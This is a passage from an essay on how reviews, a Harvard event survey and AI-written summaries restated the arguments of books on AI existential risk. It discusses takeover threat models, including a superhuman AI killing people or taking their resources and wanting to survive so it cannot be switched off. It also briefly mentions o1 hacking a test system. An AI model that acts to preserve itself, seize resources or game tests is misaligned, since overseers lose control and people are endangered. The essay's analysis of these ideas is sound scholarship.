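3. If such a system becomes superhuman, it will either kill people to stop them interfering, as ranchers shoot wolves, or ruin their habitat without thinking about them, as suburban developers do.
4. Nobody can tell when that point is near, so a company could reach it by accident.
5. By the time the danger is obvious, it will be too late.

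This restatement keeps the "if", the restriction to present methods, and the point that people die without being hated. Its only overstatement, a small one that Hanson also made, is that nobody can predict the AI's wants at all.

The reviewer understood the argument but was only partly persuaded by it. Before reading the book, the reviewer thought the idea of existential risk from AI was far-fetched, and suspiciously convenient for AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful. Afterwards the reviewer was "really just not sure". When a commenter asked whether there was at least a 5–10% chance that everyone would die, the reviewer declined to give a number but accepted at least a 10% chance of something very bad, such as the death or severe suffering of more than half of humanity.

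The reviewer could find no argument for one step, that the machine would want to survive. If training leaves it indifferent to people's survival, it might be indifferent to its own too. The blogger cipher complained about the same unstated assumption. One answer is Russell's off-switch argument, that a machine can't achieve whatever it wants if it is switched off. But two attentive readers missed this step, so the book probably didn't make it clear enough.

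The reviewer's other doubts were disagreements with the authors' reasoning. The authors argue that an AI with many preferences will have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, and will therefore want every resource it can get. The reviewer quoted this passage and replied that goals can conflict, so having more of them might make a machine less relentless. For example, the reviewer would happily kill all the mosquitoes in the back yard, but doesn't spray because the poison would also kill butterflies and fireflies.

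The reviewer also asked why there should be no period in which an AI might attack and lose. A commenter on LessWrong replied that a failed attack could persuade people not to build anything stronger, but would not change what happens if they built it anyway. The reply is correct about the wording of the thesis, but the reviewer had also suggested that a machine which could plausibly have won a war and did nothing might be harmless. If so, its good behaviour would be evidence about the next machine, and the authors would have to be less confident in the thesis.

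### The argument in Scott Alexander's words

Tom Johnson, a technical writer in Seattle, quoted the book's thesis word for word in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'* (2026), but used a paragraph from Alexander's review to restate the core argument. Alexander wrote that nobody really understands how to give AI specific goals, that "maybe" it will become smarter than people, and that maybe it will then replace them as people replaced chimps.

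Alexander's first "maybe" fits the book, whose thesis doesn't depend on anyone building a superintelligence. His second doesn't fit, because its authors are nearly certain of what would follow if someone did. Johnson then rephrased the paragraph without either "maybe". In his version, once AI reaches the threshold, humans "are no longer in control and fade from the scene". That is close to the book's level of confidence, but fading from the scene is a gentler end than the one in the title.

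The paragraph Johnson borrowed from Alexander is more cautious than the book, but the caution is Alexander's, and Johnson copied him accurately. To judge Johnson fairly, we have to compare his words with Alexander's as well as with the book. Copying is also weak evidence of understanding, and if ten bloggers quoted Alexander's paragraph, they would supply only one reading of the book.

Johnson's own sentences are therefore a better guide, and in them he restated the argument well. He explained that an AI might not want to annihilate people but could simply find them uninteresting and use their atoms for something else. His page carries a notice that some of its content is AI-assisted but doesn't mark which parts, so even these sentences may not be entirely his.

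Johnson also borrows many of his objections from MacAskill and another reviewer, Nina Panickssery, and credits both. His own objection came from having Gemini and Claude revise an essay about 20 times. The result was worse than the first draft, and he concluded that runaway self-improvement seemed unlikely without a clear measure of success. He thought such self-improvement was nearly all that separates present systems from superintelligence, whereas Harms says the book's argument doesn't need it. Johnson finished "no more concerned about superintelligent AI" than before.

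### A reader who changed his mind

cipher wrote a first, critical post at page 49 of the book's 233 pages and a second after finishing it. In the second post he reported that the authors had changed his mind about their central thesis. He now agreed that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, because nobody knows how to align it.

The book persuaded him, although he did not follow everything in it. He complained that by page 157 the authors had not clearly defined superintelligence, but Faith, who found a lot of the book too difficult, quoted the definition in her Goodreads review. He also thought the authors believed that OpenAI's o1 model really wanted to succeed when it hacked a test system, but he quoted them as writing that it "behaved as if it wanted to succeed".

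cipher accepted a version of the argument that he had partly rebuilt himself. He doubted that just any AI would develop wants, so he decided that Yudkowsky and Soares must be talking about the industry's push to build AI that acts on its own. They go further and expect training itself to produce wants. His conclusion, that such an AI would "most likely" be fantastically dangerous, is also weaker than theirs, and he called for regulation without mentioning a worldwide halt.

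Unlike most of these readers, cipher checked one restatement. The authors write that Ord gives only a 10% chance of AI destroying humanity because he expects people to come to their senses. After looking up Ord's 2024 talk, cipher found the estimates little changed and judged Ord too optimistic. Neither cipher nor the authors mentioned that Ord's figure also covers futures in which people survive.

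### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that 129 people answered a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, and that they could match 89 people who answered both.

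For the main question, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the chosen ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was, because the middle person only had to cross one boundary. In fact 54 of the 89 gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and six moved down. The movement depended on how much people said they already knew:

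| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Unchanged | Moved down | Mean change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | -4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before. Two of the ten self-described experts moved down and none moved up, but if experts were equally likely to move either way, there would be a one in four chance that both movers went down. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and the share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

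The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, its median estimate was already about 50%, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and that people may have felt pressure to report more worry after the talk. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study. The two don't mention that they had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from Soares's arguments and how much from thinking about the subject for an hour or answering the same question twice. People also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when the talk could have changed how much they thought they had known.

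The survey measured persuasion, not comprehension. Attendees didn't need to have read the book, and nobody asked them what it argues. Kestin and Soares found that people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which they took as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But people who misunderstood Soares and were persuaded by what they thought he meant could have shown the same pattern.

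The probabilities also can't show who understood the argument. Suppose one attendee fully accepts the book's thesis but sees only a 10% chance that any company will build superintelligence. If they see no other danger from AI, they would answer about 10%. Another attendee, who expects robots to become conscious and hate people, might answer 90%. The second attendee would appear far closer to Soares's view, though only the first understood his argument.

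### Testing comprehension

Kestin and Soares cite no study that tested what readers understood the arguments in these books to be. One may exist, but none of the evidence here comes from one. Such a study would need to ask people what the argument is before asking whether they agree with it.

Researchers could randomly assign people who don't know the book to read all of it, one review, only a headline, or something on another subject. The last group would show how many people get the answers right by guessing or from general knowledge. Each person would first summarise the argument from memory, and two judges who didn't know what that person had read would score each of the five parts of the claim. Specific questions would then test for mistakes that readers and reviewers have made. Do the authors predict that somebody will build a superintelligence? Does their argument require the machine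 to hate people or be conscious? Which research would they ban? How likely do they think survival is if somebody does build it?

Questions about readers' own beliefs would come last. The results could then distinguish readers who understand the book's argument but reject it from those who accept an argument that isn't in the book. A second round some weeks later would show which parts readers still remembered.

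If 60% of those who read a review and 75% of those who read the book recognised that the prediction is conditional, researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to include people who gave up on the book, because those who finish it are probably more interested.

A live audience would be much easier to test. Kestin and Soares could have learned something about comprehension by also asking in their second survey whether Soares had said superintelligence was certain to arrive.

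## Which parts of the claims survived, and why

Without a comprehension test of that kind, the best available evidence is a comparison of the restatements. Reviewers and readers usually described the harm that Russell, Ord, and Yudkowsky and Soares feared, and often gave the reason for it. They were less reliable about the conditions and about exactly what a probability referred to.

| Book | Condition | Mechanism | Outcome | Confidence | Remedy |
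|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Compatible* | Kept by most of the main reviewers | Usually kept, sometimes replaced by malice or the machine's own goals | Usually kept | Dates moved both earlier and later | Left out or shrunk in short reviews, kept in long ones |
| *The Precipice* | Rarely mentioned: that people will respond to the danger | Brief, but mostly accurate where given | Often narrowed to extinction | One in six copied correctly, one in ten for AI often left out | Too few accounts to judge |
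| *The Alignment Problem* | Mostly left out: that systems become far more capable | Narrowed to bias in the general press | Long-term danger left out by the general press, kept by some specialists | Not exaggerated | Kept in outline |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | "If" dropped by several reviewers, present methods by many more | Usually kept, sometimes turned into a wish to kill | Nearly always kept | Rounded up to certainty or softened to "may" | Usually kept, sometimes widened to all AI research |

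Ord's reviewers tended to report his number correctly but misstate the event it referred to. Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares tended to get the event right but misstate its likelihood. Nearly all of them reported that people would die, but some called this certain and others merely possible. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), published on launch day, fell between these by calling loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI. That phrase keeps the condition that such AI is built, but it allows for exceptions without indicating how few Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

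### The author's title and examples

Some reviewers took a book's message from its title. Euan Lawson, editor of the British Journal of General Practice, wrote in October 2025 that the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was "obvious from the title". Barnett and colleagues complained that the title would lead one to expect a book full of evidence for it. The title includes the outcome, which reviewers nearly always kept, but doesn't mention that the claim is limited to present methods, a detail they often dropped.

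Examples also influenced which claims survived. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* starts with biased software, and much of the general press wrote about bias. More recently, johanosteyn told readers of *AI Book Review* that the book is about credit scores, prison sentences, medical diagnoses and social feeds, and "not a theoretical puzzle". An example can also preserve the explanation behind a claim. A blogger's overview of the book repeated Christian's sorcerer's apprentice example and kept his idea that people are putting parts of the world on autopilot with incomplete instructions.

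Ord's comparison with Russian roulette probably made his estimate of one in six easier to remember but also easier to misreport, because a bullet kills, whereas the estimate includes disasters that people survive. Chivers wrote "Russian roulette" immediately after giving a one in six chance that we won't survive. A philosopher who reviewed *The Precipice* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also used the comparison, but correctly reported the figure as the chance of an existential catastrophe.

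The loss of the word "if" is harder to explain this way, because it is the first word of Yudkowsky and Soares's title and reviewers still left it out. They may have been reporting what they thought Yudkowsky and Soares believed. A December 2025 review in Lawfare opens with a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable" and said that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. Someone who remembered that post could easily treat the condition in the new book as a formality. Nothing in Reason's or Marcus's review proves that either reviewer made this inference.

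### Headline writers and reviews of several books

Chivers's review of *The Precipice* appeared under at least two headlines. The American edition of the Spectator called it "How close is humanity to destroying itself?", and The Spectator Australia's *Accidents waiting to happen* (2020) opens with the same text. Neither headline gives a probability. Chivers made his mistake about survival in the body of the article, so a headline writer can't be to blame.

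In *How to avoid extinction*, a review for Chatham House's magazine The World Today, Raines (2020) told readers that Ord explores how we avoid human extinction. Both the headline and the review narrow the outcome to extinction. By contrast, the Hofstra University review of *The Alignment Problem* has a title about whether the future of jobs is harrowing or hopeful, but the reviewer described Christian's conclusion well.

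Headlines don't always exaggerate. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* is milder than Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because it puts their thesis as a question and makes clear whose opinion it is by adding that "these writers think so". Headline writers are responsible for many of the errors that reach people who read only headlines, but not for the errors inside reviews.

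Reviewing several books together leaves less space for each, and a reviewer can judge one book by the standards of another. Susskind's book may have influenced the complaint about undefined terms that Marche relayed in the New York Times, since he praised its point about vocabulary in the same article. Dignum's comparison of *The Alignment Problem* with *Atlas of AI* may also have drawn attention towards present harms. But these are only two cases, and Reason's reviewer changed a book's thesis despite having a long article for that book alone.

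### Expertise

Knowledge of the field helped reviewers most in restating the mechanism, which nearly all the specialists who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares got right. Zvi also spelled out the condition by adding "superintelligence", present conditions and current techniques to the title in square brackets. He kept his own "probably" separate from the book's claim.

But expertise did not guarantee an accurate summary. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, and his three-premise summary was among the least accurate. Specialists can also bring in material from outside the book, as Collier did when she judged it against its authors' old blog posts.

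Some writers for general audiences restated the arguments accurately. The magazine India's World explained that engineers adjust trillions of parameters until a system gives useful outputs, and that nobody understands what happens inside. An undated review of *The Precipice* on a personal site lists extinction, permanent collapse and a locked-in dystopia separately. It is more exact than several professional reviews were on this point, and as exact as Maheshwari's academic review, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, which includes a collapse from which civilisation can't recover.

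An expert's mistake may do more damage than a layman's because readers trust it more. Under Hanson's post *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a commenter thanked him for the review and then criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for claiming that we learn "nothing about future goals" from training. The exaggeration was Hanson's, but the commenter attributed it to Yudkowsky and Soares, even though Hanson had quoted about a dozen passages from their book on the same page.

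### Hostility and unclear writing

In these cases, friendly reviews were no more accurate than unfriendly ones, which suggests that hostility wasn't the main cause of misreporting. Becker and Fodor described arguments they rejected without changing the central claims, while Gilbey and Kirkus Reviews were favorable but still misreported the arguments they described.

Reviewers' and readers' attitudes seem to have affected the direction of their errors more than the number. Friendly reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sometimes toned it down, and hostile ones described the ban, or the threat behind it, as broader than it was. Alexander noticed that bad-faith critics enjoyed overemphasising the military strikes, which he would have mentioned only briefly as standard arms control. Hashim partly blamed the authors, who he thought had described their policies in the most shocking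 way possible. He pointed out that the threat of force implicitly backs all international agreements. But Marcus and a book-club member both took the danger seriously and still stated the thesis more strongly than the book does. The book-club member thought that even radical action would leave the odds at one in six.

Authors who don't state a step clearly can't expect reviewers to report it. Christian, for example, left readers to infer the link between present failures and future ones. Similarly, two attentive readers of Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't find an explanation of why a machine would want to survive.

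Clarity depends on the reader as well as the writer. The reviewer in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for a forum of effective altruists, expected a detailed account of how modern AI works and why it could be dangerous, and was disappointed. Another semi-outsider, reviewing the same book on LessWrong, wanted a simple, clear argument and mostly got one. Vagueness can't explain the trouble with *The Precipice* either, since even Chivers began with a correct definition.

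None of these explanations covers every case. The one that fits best is that people copy something short, such as a title, a number or a vivid example, and keep a qualification if it is part of what they copy. People repeated Ord's one in six without his definition of the event, which he gave elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to present methods in their thesis but not in their title, and people who quoted the full thesis kept that limit. This explanation does not account for the lost "if".

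### Does a blunt thesis travel better?

The bluntest thesis survived much better than the most hedged one, at least in whether reviews mentioned the danger to humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares were the bluntest of these authors, and reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* could hardly avoid reporting that the pair expect superintelligence to kill everyone. Christian was the most hedged, and a person could read Kirkus's whole review of *The Alignment Problem* without learning that he discusses a threat to humanity.

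The blunt thesis also picked up errors that the hedged one escaped. Several of the main reviewers dropped the conditions from a claim about superintelligence and restated it as a prediction that superintelligence will come, but none turned Christian's gentle warning into a forecast of doom. The hedged thesis was instead often left out altogether. Whether omission or distortion is worse depends on what the author wants. Readers can't act on a danger they have never heard of, but they may also see no reason to act on one they think is inevitable.

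The two books also differ in subject and publicity, and millions of people were using chatbots by the time the blunter one came out, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of bluntness. A fair test would give similar readers two versions of one chapter, differing only in how bluntly the author states the thesis.

### How often science news exaggerates

Research on science news gives a rough baseline for errors of this kind. *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the research, with the original journal articles.

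They looked for three ways of going beyond the article: giving more direct advice, making a stronger causal claim from a correlation, and applying findings from animals, cells or simulations to people. An example of the second would be a newspaper reporting that wine increases the risk of cancer when the study found only that wine drinkers have higher cancer rates.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the release had it | News stories, if it didn't |
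|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying findings to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Between 36% and 47% of news stories went further than the article they reported on, depending on the type of exaggeration. Much of the exaggeration was already in the press releases, which universities rarely issue without the scientists' approval. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the errors. Something in an article might lead a press officer and a journalist to the same exaggeration independently.

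Later work found lower rates of exaggeration in press releases but the same connection with the news. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* reports that the group's next study, of journal press releases, found exaggerated advice in 23% and exaggerated causal claims in 21%. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstated causal claims fell from 28% of releases in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the original study attracted wide publicity. The confidence intervals overlap (16–45% and 6–25%), so the drop may be partly chance.

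None of this research concerns the four books or their reviews. Its percentages also can't be used as a standard for judging the reviewers, because nobody drew a representative sample of reviews, and Sumner and colleagues counted only exaggeration. They would have missed Kirkus's statement that humanity "may not survive", which is too mild.

The studies do suggest checking the publisher's own copy. The promotional description of *Human Compatible* begins with the popular belief that "conflict between humans and machines" is inevitable, and Library Journal's notice described the danger in nearly the same words. The similarity could be a coincidence, but Polhemus seems to have borrowed from Christian's cover copy in the same way. Publishers Weekly's altered subtitle, though, doesn't seem to have come from the publisher.

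### Summaries written by AI

Readers may now learn about a book from a chatbot's summary instead of a reviewer's. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, had ten language models summarize 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from science and medicine, producing 4,900 summaries. They checked whether each summary broadened the original claim by dropping a quantity, putting a past result in the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

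One of the articles found that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The finding applied to particular doses over 26 weeks, in patients taking certain other treatments or none. The model LLaMA 3.3 summarised this as showing that the drug is effective and safe for young people with the disease. Reviewers similarly broadened Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis when they dropped "using current techniques".

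Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The number rose to 46 in DeepSeek's summaries with a simple prompt, and to 93 in LLaMA 3.3's summaries when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points. Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. But the experts were writing for other experts, and a newspaper journalist might have done worse.

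They recommend Anthropic's Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. That result is fragile for the newest Claude model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It produced 40 broad conclusions from the 100 medical abstracts and ChatGPT-4.5 produced 41, yet only ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the originals was statistically significant. Companies have since released many newer models, so these rates can't be used to predict what today's chatbots would do.

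Peters and Chin-Yee did not test books, but AI-written accounts of these books already exist. The PrometheusRoot site's summary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* still contains a chatbot's offer to save the text to a folder. Its first key point is fairly accurate and limits the claim about unpredictable values to modern machine learning. The site's page on *Human Compatible*, which may also be AI-written, correctly attributes the danger to competence rather than rebellion. But it also contains the claim that the standard model "is going to get us killed", whereas Russell thought people could avoid this by changing the model. Two pages are too few to show whether chatbots do better or worse than reviewers.

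### What follows for books as a medium

Vaughan and the Centre for Effective Altruism concluded that people with nuanced ideas should be wary of the mass media, and the coverage of Yudkowsky and Soares is good evidence for this. Someone who rejects their book because of Reason's version of it may also be less willing to listen next time. But the New York Review of Books gave general readers one of the fullest accounts of Ord's argument, so an article's length may matter more than the size of its audience. Newspapers can also review a trade book whether or not its author wants them to.

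The evidence is mixed on whether books themselves convey ideas accurately and the loss happens in the coverage. Alexander argued that even people who think they know the case for AI danger have probably heard only a few stray sentences of it, so exposing tens of thousands of them to several chapters is valuable. The accurate summaries by the LessWrong semi-outsider and Lovelace, both new to the subject, support him. But some of the Goodreads members who misdescribed the remedy had apparently read the book, and Piper, in The Argument, was reading closely when she found half of the book's reasoning missing. A book's title and its publisher's description can also each introduce an error before any reviewer is involved.

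One argument for accepting some distortion in exchange for reach is that most people have heard little about AI. Alexander cited 2025 figures that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it. He also considered the view that a book is "a ritual object used to power a media blitz" and that it leaves a paragraph or so in the public mind. If so, what matters is that the paragraph is roughly right. Kirkus's version is too mild, but it would tell a newcomer that serious people fear extinction and want governments to act. Piper reports Yudkowsky's related argument that moderation can itself mislead, because someone who predicts the end of life on Earth and then asks for voluntary audits sounds as though they don't believe the prediction.

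Collier rejects this bargain because "details matter". Different accounts of how AI might take over call for different research and laws, and she thinks the strict limits on chips follow from Yudkowsky and Soares's account. The reviews partly support her. Softening 98% to "may" still leaves a reason for a treaty, but calling superintelligence inevitable makes a treaty pointless. Distortions of similar size can therefore have very different effects.

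Distortion may also increase coverage less than its defenders suppose. In the study by Sumner and colleagues, 59% of press releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others. The figures were 57% and 50% for exaggerated causal claims, and 50% and 43% for exaggeration in applying findings to people. Each gap is small enough to be due to chance, though all three favour exaggeration. Caveats did not visibly reduce coverage: 69% of releases that qualified their causal claims were covered, compared with 51% of those that didn't. However, few releases had such caveats, and press officers may have included them only when they already expected interest.
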